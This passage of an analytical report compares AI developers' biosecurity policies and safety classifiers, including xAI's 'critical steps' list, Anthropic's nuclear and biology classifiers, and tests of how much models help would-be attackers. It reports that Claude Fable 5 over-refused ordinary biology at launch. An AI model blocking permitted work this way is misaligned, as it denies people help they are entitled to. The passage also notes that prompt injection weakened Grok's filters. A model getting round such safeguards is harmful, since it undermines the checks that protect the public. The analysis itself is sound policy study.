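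Notice matters most to businesses that build products on Claude. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a law firm's guide to the changes, points out that a company with a customer-facing chatbot may be at risk from its users' behaviour, and should check whether its terms of use cover conduct that would breach Anthropic's policy. A list of forbidden acts is much easier to add to those terms than a ban on "dangerous materials".

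A list should also make enforcement more consistent, though this has not been measured. Two reviewers looking at the same account should be less likely to disagree about whether the user tried to test or deploy a weapon than about whether a material is dangerous.

But a list makes omissions more noticeable. The treaties ban stockpiling and retaining weapons, for instance, while Anthropic's list has no verb for keeping one. To guard against gaps, Anthropic introduces its clauses with "This includes", which makes them examples and leaves the heading to define the scope. The heading does this poorly here, because keeping a weapon is neither developing nor designing one. Anthropic's general ban on illegal activity would cover most such cases. But the more the company relies on unlisted prohibitions, the less users can learn from the list about what is banned, since they can't assume that an unlisted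 act is allowed.

Overlapping clauses cause trouble when their conditions differ. A quarry that lawfully buys blasting charges complies with the clause on illegal acquisition but breaks a literal reading of the CBRN clause, which bans acquiring "explosive or improvised explosive devices" outright. The CBRN clause also covers chemical weapons precursors, some of which are ordinary industrial chemicals. In 2025 Anthropic prohibited acquiring precursors only if the buyer got around regulatory controls. A company that enriches uranium for power stations has a similar problem, because Anthropic now gives enrichment as an example of "weapons-critical technology". Anthropic is unlikely to suspend the quarry or the fuel company, but their lawyers still have to decide whether to rely on that.

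The more serious risk is to defensive work, which also involves testing and planning for attacks. A company that makes gas detectors has to test them against something dangerous, and an emergency planner may have to imagine a release to decide where ambulances should wait. A fair reader would allow both, since neither is testing a weapon or planning an attack. Scientists testing a new antiviral are in a harder position, because asking Claude to help design resistant variants fits the clause on enhancement. The Biological Weapons Convention would not prohibit that work in itself, because the scientists' purpose is protective.

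The older wording also covered these scientists, since it banned modifying dangerous materials, and it was less clear about what they were allowed to do. On balance the list improves on the 2024 clause, but it still lacks the purpose test that lets the treaties use broad verbs safely.

Anthropic could add an exemption like the one in its cybersecurity section, but biology researchers would find it harder to prove that they qualify. A security tester can show written permission from a computer system's owner, whereas influenza has no owner to give permission, and anyone can claim to be doing defensive research. Limiting the exemption to users who have passed the Life Sciences Verification Program would avoid much of this problem, because Anthropic already checks those applicants against its criteria. Currently, a verified vaccine laboratory may meet fewer blocks, but the policy it has agreed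 to does not clearly permit its work.

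## xAI's list of critical steps: a policy that may restrict theory

OpenAI expressly lets its models give general explanations of biology, and Anthropic permits them by leaving them off its list of prohibited acts. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had a stricter written policy. In August 2025 it published a list of "critical steps" towards biological and chemical weapons where it restricted its models' help. One of these steps was understanding how certain pathogen traits work at the molecular level. xAI dropped the list in its current framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026.

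### From benchmarks to steps and back to intent

xAI (2025) dated the first draft of its *Risk Management Framework* 10 February 2025. The framework describes how the company handles dangerous capabilities, so it governs xAI's own conduct, while a separate acceptable use policy binds users. The draft had no list of steps. xAI planned to test Grok on hazardous knowledge and to consider its safeguards adequate only if the scores stayed within set limits. The limits were still placeholders. For a test of practical virology, xAI gave 15 per cent as an example, when expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent and the best models scored 35.4 per cent. A limit of that kind caps a model's score across virology as a whole and doesn't single out the knowledge an attacker most needs.

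In a second February draft, xAI added an exception for information that is "readily and easily available, including by an internet search".

xAI (2025) introduced the critical steps on 20 August. Its method was to work out which steps hold an attacker back in a major risk scenario, and then to put several layers of safeguards at those steps. xAI also calls them bottlenecks. It said it had identified them with SecureBio, the US standards agency NIST, the research organisation RAND and EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists.

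| xAI's heading | What xAI restricts help with | Nearest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Ideas or plans for creating a pathogen or chemical weapon that could cause severe harm | Planning |
| Circumvention | Getting round supply-chain controls | Acquisition |
| Materials | Acquiring or producing agents on official control lists | Acquisition, production |
| Theory | Understanding the molecular mechanisms behind certain pathogen traits, or ways to alter them | Enhancement, but also mechanism-level science |
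| Methods | Laboratory techniques for pathogens that infect animals | Production, enhancement |

xAI's list has no heading for weaponization or delivery, which xAI left to its more general rules. Under those rules, its models refuse requests that show clear criminal intent and apply "heightened safeguards" to requests that risk helping someone use a weapon of mass destruction. The list also has no critical steps for nuclear or radiological weapons. xAI judged that its models added little risk there, because governments tightly control nuclear materials and xAI was reasonably confident that the models had not learned any secret nuclear information.

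xAI (2025) renamed the document the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* on 30 December, two days before California's SB 53 took effect, and adopted that law's definition of catastrophic risk. It kept every step on the list, including Theory.

xAI (2026) removed the whole list in the June version. The company still says that it identifies bottlenecks and guards them, but it no longer says what they are or which outside experts help to find them. Heightened safeguards now apply when a user's prompt demonstrates intent to develop, use or spread weapons of mass destruction. The exception for information that is easy to find online has gone too.

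xAI hasn't explained why it dropped the list. One possible reason is security, since a published list tells attackers which subjects the filters watch. Another is that the company worries about refusing too much. In xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), a post from September, the company rates the risk of refusing useful biological work "as equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use". It would be hard to hold that view and also filter out explanations of how viruses spread.

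### How much science the Theory step restricted

The full wording of the step is "understanding molecular mechanisms governing, or methods for altering, certain pathogen traits", with transmissibility and virulence as examples. Restricting methods for altering traits is an ordinary limit on enhancement, but the step also covers the science of how those traits work, which most other policies do not restrict.

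How far the restriction reached depends partly on whether Theory is a separate step or part of Materials. In August, xAI announced "5 critical steps" but printed only four main headings, with Theory indented under Materials. The count reaches five only if Theory is its own step, so the indent is probably a formatting mistake. Materials covers only agents on official control lists, so if Theory belongs under it, the restriction does not cover a question about the common cold. If Theory is a separate step, its main limit is the vague word "certain". In December, xAI removed the number but kept the indent, which made the intended reading harder to determine.

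xAI also described the restriction in two ways that don't match. It said that it stops its models from giving "detailed information or substantial assistance" at the critical steps, which would leave room for a general explanation. But a few lines later it said that its filters block "information that could accelerate user learning" related to those steps. Any decent explanation accelerates learning.

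The exception for easily available information would have allowed most textbook science, but xAI weakened it. In the second February draft, the company wrote that it "will allow" such answers. By August, it had changed the wording to "may selectively allow", so a student asking about molecular mechanisms might get an answer but wasn't guaranteed one.

This uncertainty arises because xAI uses its list of critical steps as the list of subjects its filters look for, and it published no class of permitted explanations. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps its critical steps separate from its taxonomy of answers.

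### Why some viruses spread more easily than others

Suppose a student asks Grok and ChatGPT why some viruses spread more easily than others. Much of a good answer would cover how people catch each virus, how soon they become infectious and how many of those around them are already immune, none of which requires discussing molecules. A fuller answer would add, in general terms, that some viruses are better than others at attaching to cells in the nose and throat.

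Under OpenAI's taxonomy, both parts are Low Risk Dual Use Biology, and the student gets an explanation. The wording leaves some doubt only if the explanation is specific enough to directly empower someone to do the work.

Under xAI's 2025 list, the part about people is unrestricted. The part about cells falls within Theory on a plain reading. Whether Grok should provide it depends on which of xAI's two descriptions applies and whether the company uses its exception. Grok probably should have answered, because the question is general and any search engine will answer it, but a developer writing a filter from this text could reasonably have blocked the question.

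Under the June 2026 version, the heightened safeguards don't apply because the student has shown no intent to build a weapon. One oddly worded sentence could still cause trouble. xAI says it trains its models to decline requests that show clear intent to engage in "criminal or dual-use activity". Read literally, "dual-use activity" covers nearly all of microbiology, but xAI presumably means dual-use work with a harmful aim.

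The texts differ more if the student then asks which changes would help a particular strain of bird flu spread between people. The 2025 list clearly restricts the answer, as a method for altering a trait. OpenAI would probably treat the question as high-risk and allow only general information. Under xAI's current text, the answer depends on the student's intent, including whether the student is identifiably trying to find information that enables the creation of a dangerous agent. The question alone doesn't reveal that intent.

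### The case for guarding a bottleneck

xAI doesn't set out in full why it prefers a few steps to the whole sequence, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. If a project has several necessary steps, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each one. Take an attacker with three steps to complete and a one in two chance at each with a model's help, which makes 12.5 per cent overall. If the attacker would manage the hardest step only 5 per cent of the time without the model, refusing help at that step alone cuts the overall chance to 1.25 per cent. These figures are invented, and they assume that success at one step doesn't affect the others, but they show why one well-placed refusal can do most of the work.

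Refusing to help with an easy step achieves very little, because someone who would succeed nine times in ten with a search engine hardly needs the chatbot. Each stage that a developer restricts also blocks more legitimate questions from students and researchers. A developer that restricts only the hard steps can still answer questions about the rest of the science.

The calculation fails if the attacker can get past the guarded step another way. If the same attacker has a second route that works 30 per cent of the time, the chance of passing that step rises to about one in three, and the overall chance rises back above 8 per cent. The second route could be an expert accomplice or another company's model, so xAI's safeguards protect much less if a comparable model elsewhere answers the same question. AI agents may also increasingly help users rebuild restricted biological tools from public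 material, or find alternative tools that bypass existing safeguards, according to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

The main weakness of Theory as a bottleneck is that an attacker may be able to skip the step. Enhancement is optional, as Batalis points out, so a person who plans to use an unmodified pathogen doesn't need to know what governs its transmissibility. That knowledge matters much more to someone who wants a more dangerous agent, which is a good reason to restrict methods for altering traits. But the general mechanisms are in textbooks, so they aren't much of a bottleneck for anyone.

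Bottlenecks can also change, or people can misjudge them from the start. Many safety assessments assume that a novice with only written instructions will fail for lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill learned at the bench. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute this, partly by citing a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build an explosive. They think that relying on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. If they are right, developers that count on attackers lacking this skill have to guard something else. xAI says it will review its framework periodically, but since June outsiders cannot check from the published text whether its bottlenecks are up to date.

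xAI's 2025 list was also too broad to keep most of the promised openness. It reached from planning through most of production and enhancement, and the Methods step included routine techniques for growing and studying animal viruses. The vaccine researcher whose virus keeps dying in culture would have run straight into it. For virologists, the list was close to a ban on the whole laboratory phase, with exceptions for the vetted customers that xAI chose to trust.

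### What tests show about Grok

xAI set itself a limit in the 2025 versions: its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on a test that it built with SecureBio. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the company reported that its filter missed 3 per cent of direct requests for restricted biology and, after rounding, none of those for restricted chemistry. When testers added a prompt injection, which is text meant to hijack the system's instructions, the filter missed 20 per cent and 12 per cent. The direct results are within the limit and the results under attack are well outside it, though xAI didn't say whether the limit applied to attacks. It also didn't publish how often the filter blocked harmless questions, which is the figure that would show whether students were losing explanations.

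In *RefusalBench*, an outside test of how models respond to prompts about biological research, Grok 4.20 refused 3 per cent of benign prompts. That was the lowest rate among nine models that reliably refused clearly dangerous prompts, and the highest was 91 per cent. xAI had released Grok 4.20 by April 2026, when Theory was still on its list, and said in the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) that its filter still refused almost all direct requests for restricted knowledge. So Grok doesn't seem to have blocked basic biology on a large scale. But the result doesn't show how Grok treated questions about transmissibility, because an average over many benign prompts could hide a few blocked subjects.

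Tests of the newer Grok 4.6 fit the June framework's emphasis on intent fairly well. Wintermute and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 61 routine research tasks and 46 that look routine but conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and supporting software, refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent on the hazardous ones. Many systems refused the routine tasks at least as often as the hazardous ones, usually because a filter blocked the request before the model reasoned about it.

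According to xAI, LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, ran the benchmark on Grok 4.6 and found that it refused 59.2 per cent of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8 per cent of the routine ones. No other model LatchBio tested scored above 50 per cent on both, but Grok still failed to refuse about four in ten of the concealed hazards. Nearly all of its refusals came from the model's own reasoning. It would help with neutralising a toxin, for example, but not with redesigning one. LatchBio also found that earlier versions of Grok 4.6 did worse, so someone using it in August may have had a noticeably different model from the one LatchBio praised in September.

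The company's own figures fit a rule about intent less well. xAI, which now also uses the name SpaceXAI, reports in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* that Grok refused 90.7 per cent of the most severe questions on an internal biology test, up from 83.3 per cent for Grok 4.5. The company describes these questions as "non-malicious", but says they could help with work towards a weapon. Refusing an honest question because the answer is dangerous is much closer to the deleted list of critical steps than to the framework that replaced it.

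## Two Anthropic classifiers: nuclear questions and biology questions

xAI published its list of critical steps but not the detailed rules behind its filters. Anthropic has said more about how it builds classifiers, and two of them had very different results. A classifier for nuclear weapons questions, built with the US government in 2025, raised no false alarms in testing. The biology classifier on Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, diverted almost every biology question at launch.

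### How written rules become a classifier

Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of principles defining which content the classifier should allow and which it should block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but blocking recipes for mustard gas.

Claude then helps write many invented requests and answers for every class of content, both harmless and harmful. Anthropic translates some into other languages and rewrites others in different styles, so that the classifier learns to recognise more than one way of asking. It trains one classifier to check users' requests and another to check the model's answers. The training also includes a fixed set of harmless queries from a contractor, to reduce needless blocking.

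The wording of a rule therefore affects the classifier only through the examples generated from it. If the rule says that a model may explain how a toxin works but not how to make it, Claude can easily write clear cases on both sides. The classifier will handle the requests in between much less predictably unless someone has written rules for them. But a developer who finds a mistake can change the rule, generate new examples and retrain without collecting real conversations about weapons.

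Anthropic's prototype refused too many harmless queries. An updated version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, a difference that was not statistically significant, and increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent. The small rise in refusals is reassuring for the average user, but chemists could still be refused often. If 20 of those conversations had been about toxic chemicals, blocking all of them would have added only 0.4 points.

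### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic developed the nuclear classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency within the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff tested Claude models in a secure environment for a year, then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators meant to distinguish worrying conversations about developing nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic. The indicators served much the same purpose as a constitution, though Anthropic doesn't use that term for them.

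Testing was difficult because the NNSA had to keep secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic therefore created test prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

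The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged none of the benign ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) noted that it labelled the remaining 5.2 per cent of harmful queries as benign.

The zero false-positive rate is limited evidence because the test contained few benign prompts. Anthropic reports that 96.2 per cent of all labels were correct, and the other 3.8 per cent were all missed weapons queries. Since the classifier missed 5.2 per cent of the weapons queries, about 73 per cent of the prompts must have been weapons queries, which leaves roughly 80 benign prompts in a set of 300. Labelling all 80 correctly is a good result, but it is statistically compatible with a true false-positive rate of nearly 4 per cent. Anthropic also refined the classifier between rounds of testing, which may have fitted it to prompts of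 this kind.

When Anthropic tried the classifier on a percentage of Claude's real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, which had put nuclear weapons back in the news. The company corrected these mistakes with hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together and so has more context than the classifier. The classifier also correctly flagged some concerning prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

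Anthropic described this deployment as monitoring, which means false alarms do much less damage. If a classifier only flags a conversation for review, a student asking about the news still gets an answer while a second system finds that the question was harmless. A classifier that has to block or reroute a request immediately must act before any such review.

### Why nuclear questions may be easier to sort

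Anthropic introduces its nuclear classifier by saying that nuclear technology is inherently dual-use, since the same physics applies to reactors and bombs. But several features of the nuclear field probably make harmful requests easier to tell from harmless ones than they are in biology.

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Both are very hard to make, and governments guard them closely. Hardly anyone has an innocent private reason to ask how to get enough for a bomb. No comparable obstacle covers all of biology. Anthropic says that cheaper DNA synthesis, standard reagent kits and easy access to basic laboratory machines are making materials easier to acquire. Thousands of honest laboratories routinely make the same purchases, so a question about such purchases reveals little about the asker's intent.

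The United States has also restricted information on the design of nuclear weapons since 1946. People who legitimately work on these designs use secure government systems and have no good reason to ask a public chatbot for help. A developer can therefore block detailed design questions without hindering many professionals. Vaccine researchers, by contrast, do much of their work with published methods and on ordinary computers.

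Vocabulary also helps distinguish harmless nuclear questions from weapons questions. An engineer asking about reactor coolant or a doctor asking about the dose for a scan uses terms that have little to do with building a bomb. But in biology, someone who wants to grow, purify and store a virus would describe the work in much the same words whether it was for a vaccine or a weapon.

Enrichment is an exception. It raises the proportion of the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and a plant that makes fuel for power stations can use the same basic technology to make material for a bomb. Fuel engineers and weapons engineers therefore discuss the same machines, and their work differs mainly in how far they enrich the uranium. This overlap is also a problem for Anthropic's Usage Policy when it is applied to companies that make power-station fuel.

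Enrichment is also a subject of public debate. Anthropic doesn't say which events in the Middle East led to the false alarms, but Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025, two months before the company described the classifier. Anyone following that news might reasonably have asked how close Iran was to a weapon. The question's topic and even the stage of weapons development it concerned would be warning signs for a classifier, although the person only wanted to understand the news.

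Questions about radiological weapons would probably be harder to classify than questions about nuclear ones, because hospitals and factories routinely use radioactive sources. The indicators the NNSA supplied concern nuclear weapons development, so the test results don't show how well a classifier would handle questions about those sources.

### Fable 5 and the near-total block on biology

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards in some areas and was available only to a small group of organisations. When a safety classifier fires in Fable 5, the system sends the request to a weaker model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. At launch, this was Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the rerouted requests included certain questions about cybersecurity,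 biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities, and that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk ones.

A fallback is less severe than a refusal. Someone who asks about a blood test still gets an answer, and the weaker model may answer a simple question just as well. The loss is greater for difficult research. Anthropic says Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 where the classifiers trigger, so a biologist whose questions triggered them was in effect using the older model.

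Anthropic warned in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, but said they triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That average covers all users, including programmers and accountants who never ask about biology. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so the rate for biologists must have been close to 100 per cent.

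The restriction was awkward because Anthropic had promoted the model for biology. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that the company claimed a big lead in drug discovery and scientific research, and that researchers were angry to learn that an earlier model would answer questions in some of these areas.

Many complaints had nothing to do with drug discovery. In the guest post *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist complained that Fable 5's safeguards blocked questions about personal health problems and undergraduate coursework. The biologist also suspected that a history of interest in biology alone could trigger a refusal, but offered no test of this. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, users said that harmless requests had set off the safeguards and that some sessions had stopped mid-task.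 One observer said that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made", and the over-blocking had become a running joke.

These accounts are anecdotes, and none gives an error rate. But Anthropic doesn't dispute the general picture. At launch, it described the safeguards as stricter than would be ideal.

### The August rewrite

On 7 August, two months after the launch, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the biology classifier's constitution. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company described harmless uses in much more detail and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. The announcement only outlines the revised rules.

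Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's own testing. Users could expect Fable 5 itself to help more often with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons, and doctors could expect more help with clinical tasks. The remaining fallbacks went to Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8.

If the classifier caught dangerous requests as reliably as before, nearly all of the fallbacks that disappeared were needless by Anthropic's own standards. That would be about 85 in every 100 biology fallbacks under the old rules. This calculation assumes the figure covers all biology-related fallbacks across Anthropic's products, as the company said in August. A few weeks later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it only to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If that narrower description is right, fallbacks across all biology questions could have fallen much less.

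Anthropic kept virology, toxicology and molecular design restricted. The restriction depends much more on the subject and the professional use of an answer than on the stage of weapons development. For example, a medical student who asks how vaccine makers grow a virus and a vaccine engineer who asks why her latest batch failed are both asking about production. The student should now usually get an answer from Fable 5, but the engineer's question goes to Opus 5 because it is professional virology.

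Some restricted work doesn't belong to any stage of a weapons programme. A chemist who checks whether a new cancer drug might damage the liver is doing toxicology, and if she redesigns the drug to prevent that damage, she is doing molecular design. A rule based on stages would give no obvious reason to stop her, because she isn't trying to obtain, produce or enhance anything dangerous.

As a result, Fable 5 is more likely to answer a beginner than an expert, because a beginner needs an explanation, while a professional usually needs operational detail. People usually do the opposite, as when a pharmacist tells a toxicologist more than they would tell a stranger. But a classifier can't check who is asking, so a more expert-sounding question may just be a request for a more dangerous answer.

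Anthropic doesn't say why it chose whole fields, but a field is probably easier for a classifier to recognise than a user's purpose or the stage of a project. Virology requests contain distinctive terms, but they often don't reveal the purpose, and the stage can be unclear if a user asks for one small piece of a project at a time. Restricting the whole field means the classifier doesn't have to judge purpose or stage, but it also blocks many people who pose no threat.

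Only some of those cases count as mistakes under Anthropic's method. The company divides content into clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely benign and clearly benign, and it intends to block the first two. It also blocks some very likely benign requests as a safety margin, and the August update mostly made this margin smaller. The cancer chemist's request is dual-use, so the classifier works as Anthropic intends when it reroutes it. She would still call this a false positive because her request is harmless. Anthropic's false-positive rate can therefore fall without helping drug researchers.

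### Live vaccines, captopril and the case for a broad block

Anthropic blocks so much mainly because it considers Fable 5 unusually capable. The company says the model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant uplift, including capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If that is right, the usual argument for openness, that the information is already in textbooks, doesn't apply to the model's most advanced answers.

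Its other reason is that useful and harmful biology can involve the same steps. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, usually in a weakened form. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A ban on producing anything dangerous would have stopped both kinds of work.

The vaccine example is the stronger of the two. Growing a pathogen is close to what an attacker would need to do, and many pathogens can spread between people. The captopril example shows that a medicine can begin with a poison, but a venom component isn't contagious and would be a poor way to cause a catastrophe. A classifier with a severity threshold, like the one Pannu and colleagues recommend for AI testing, could let the captopril project through and still stop work on a dangerous virus. The captopril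 example therefore supports caution about judging by stage, but it doesn't show that all of toxicology needs to be restricted.

A broad block would also hinder the work described in both examples. Anthropic says it has to accept this because sophisticated attackers know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. It cites the US Intelligence Community's 2026 threat assessment, according to which several states likely maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such states have trained scientists, so a lack of laboratory skill is unlikely to hold them back. They may also be better at obtaining access through a front company or a stolen account, which a classifier can't prevent.

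Anthropic also says that holding Fable 5 back until the biology safeguards were more precise would have delayed its release by weeks or months. Blocking nearly the whole field let the company give the model to programmers and lawyers straight away. Biologists still had the older models they had been using, so the block left them little worse off than a delay for everyone would have, but it put them behind users in other fields.

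Outsiders can't easily judge how large the danger is. In September, after expert testing, automated tests and an exercise that paired biologists with AI specialists, Anthropic found the newer Mythos 5.1 more capable than Mythos 5 but still short of the next risk tier in its safety policy. It kept the same restrictions on research biology. Anthropic can say without contradiction that a model gives significant uplift and falls short of the next tier, but whether a field-wide restriction is proportionate depends heavily on how far short the model falls.

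### The case against blocking a field

The anonymous biologist objects that all technology is dual-use, so the label can't justify a restriction by itself. The biologist argues that Anthropic has to show that its model adds more harm than benefit, to an unusual degree. The post appeared soon after Fable 5's launch, while the model was offline. The US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, and the biologist feared that officials would next require similar biology restrictions for every new model. Such a rule would do far more damage than one company's block, because researchers couldn't switch to a competitor.

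The biologist argues that slow experiments on real organisms limit progress in biology more than intelligence does, and that no amount of reasoning can replace them. If this is true, an attacker with a highly capable chatbot still faces months of failed experiments, and Anthropic is overestimating the risk. The biologist also expects capabilities to grow gradually enough for governments to respond to real evidence instead of imagined disasters.

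This argument weakens the case that the block harms medicine. If experiments are the bottleneck for attackers, they are the bottleneck for drug researchers too, and losing access to Fable 5 would hinder those researchers less. Yet the biologist writes in the same post that frontier models could save millions of lives. The two claims are compatible only if AI helps medicine more than it helps weapons development. That may well be true, since medicine has far more skilled people and laboratories ready to use a good idea, but the biologist doesn't argue for it in detail.

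Anthropic's results are better evidence of what researchers might lose. The company used Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that attach to chosen targets, an early step towards many drugs, and sent the designs to outside laboratories. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15 per cent. One target was a protein from the Nipah virus, which kills a large share of the people it infects. A protein that attaches to this target might become the basis of a treatment. But the project involves both molecular design and virology, so if a scientist tried it with the public version, their requests would be sent to a weaker model.

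The biologist also complains that outsiders cannot inspect the tests behind Anthropic's claims about biological risk, and questions how a multiple-choice virology exam measures the danger a model poses. To judge the company's competence, the biologist examined BioMysteryBench, a separate Anthropic benchmark that outsiders can see, and reported several errors. One question asked which human organ a dataset came from, although the genes appeared to be from a mouse.

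These errors are a fair reason for doubt, but they are only indirect evidence. BioMysteryBench tests the analysis of biological data, not help with weapons. The biologist also hadn't verified every question and admitted that some of the criticisms might be mistaken. Anthropic has a good reason to keep some tests private, since a public test on evading DNA screening could help an attacker. Giving independent reviewers access to the tests would address much of this complaint without making the questions public. Mechanize, a company that builds environments for training AI models, sponsored the post, and the biologist cites the company's essays in support.

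The August rewrite showed that critics were right about the launch classifier blocking a great deal of harmless biology, and that Anthropic could fix much of this within a couple of months, as it had said. The rewrite did much less to settle whether drug researchers should have to use a weaker model.

### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic offers those researchers trusted access. When Fable 5 came out, The Decoder reported that the company planned to give selected researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards, while keeping the cybersecurity ones. The programme that followed, the Life Sciences Verification Program, loosens the biology safeguards on Claude models for life science professionals but does not remove them. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind line works on a similar principle.

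Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and by September 2026 had enrolled the first participants, who could use Mythos 5.1 for professional research and development. At that time, the model was available only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. A vaccine laboratory in another country might therefore have had a good reason to use the model but been unable to get access.

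Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) invites organisations working on beneficial biomedical research to apply for Mythos through the recently expanded programme. It doesn't say how many have been accepted or how long vetting takes.

Members also give up some privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to monitor for misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that eligible cybersecurity customers with an existing zero-data-retention agreement can keep it for now, but mentions no such arrangement for life scientists. This could matter to a drug company with an unpublished molecule. Anthropic is introducing a system that stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure, which should reduce the problem once available.

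The public model has changed more slowly than the programme for vetted users:

| Version | Biology questions the public model answers itself | Where the rest go | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Very few | Opus 4.8 | None |
| Fable 5, August 2026 | Many everyday health and educational questions, and more clinical ones | Opus 5 | About 85 per cent fewer biology fallbacks |
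| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Much the same | Opus 5 | No further reduction announced |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | More than before, but not most research tasks | Opus 5 | About 40 per cent fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported the latest reduction, which Anthropic measured in early testing. If the two percentages are comparable, 100 fallbacks at launch would have become 15 in August and 9 in November. The percentages may not be comparable, because people use the models differently over time and Anthropic's descriptions of the August figure don't match. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, but Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks.

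The weaker line of models is also catching up. In Anthropic's latest protein design test, Claude Opus 5.5, from the supposedly less capable line, scored 82.6 per cent with its safeguards turned off. Mythos 5.1, released only weeks earlier, scored 79.1 per cent, and Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 per cent. This may be why Fable 5.2 still sends biology questions to the older Opus 5. Sending risky questions to a weaker model protects the public only while that model is weak enough, so Anthropic will have to choose between leaving biologists with an ageing model and relying on safeguards in a newer one.

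## Tests of which stages hold people back

Policies that allow explanations but withhold practical help rest partly on the claim that most people who understand a weapon still can't build one, and that practical help would change this more than an explanation would. Researchers have tested parts of this claim by marking answers to questions, by grading plans and, in a few cases, by observing novices in a laboratory. Models have looked far more helpful in the first two kinds of test than in the laboratory, so a claim about uplift means little unless readers know how it was measured.

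### What past weapons programmes suggest

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the usual example of how hard the practical work can be. It had money, several years and members with scientific training. It tried to make biological weapons before it killed more than a dozen people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its germ and toxin attacks caused no confirmed deaths. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed members of the cult for a 2011 study at the Center for a New American Security. They concluded that the cult found chemical weapons more accessible than biological ones and had trouble dispersing both.

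Aum Shinrikyo's failures don't show that any single stage was the hard one. Scientists later matched the anthrax the cult sprayed in Tokyo in 1993 to a strain used in animal vaccines, so that attack would probably have failed even with flawless production and delivery.

State programmes had far more people and still struggled. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed scientists from the Soviet and American programmes, argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that much of the know-how was held by teams rather than written down, and was hard to transfer between laboratories. Brent and McKelvey think safety assessments rely too heavily on this tacit knowledge as a barrier.

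History can't settle that dispute, because attacks may be rare for other reasons. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, points out that most people don't want to commit terrorism and that the few who do rarely have the necessary expertise and resources. If motive explains most of the rarity, the small number of attacks is weak evidence that the laboratory work is hard. These programmes also had no access to chatbots.

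### Written answers, stage by stage

OpenAI's 2024 trial is still one of the few to give people a task for every stage. Specialists scored each answer for accuracy (whether it had all the key steps), completeness (whether it had the unwritten details those steps need) and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and asked participants how difficult it was.

Access to GPT-4 raised mean completeness by 0.82 points out of ten among the biologists and 0.41 among the students, similar to the small gains in accuracy. Innovation scores were low in every group, and the model saved no time. None of the differences was significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. This correction is normal because a researcher who makes dozens of comparisons will find a few large differences by luck. But OpenAI pointed out that in a safety test, missing a danger may be much worse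 than raising a false alarm. If the company had tested only total accuracy, without the correction, the difference would have been significant.

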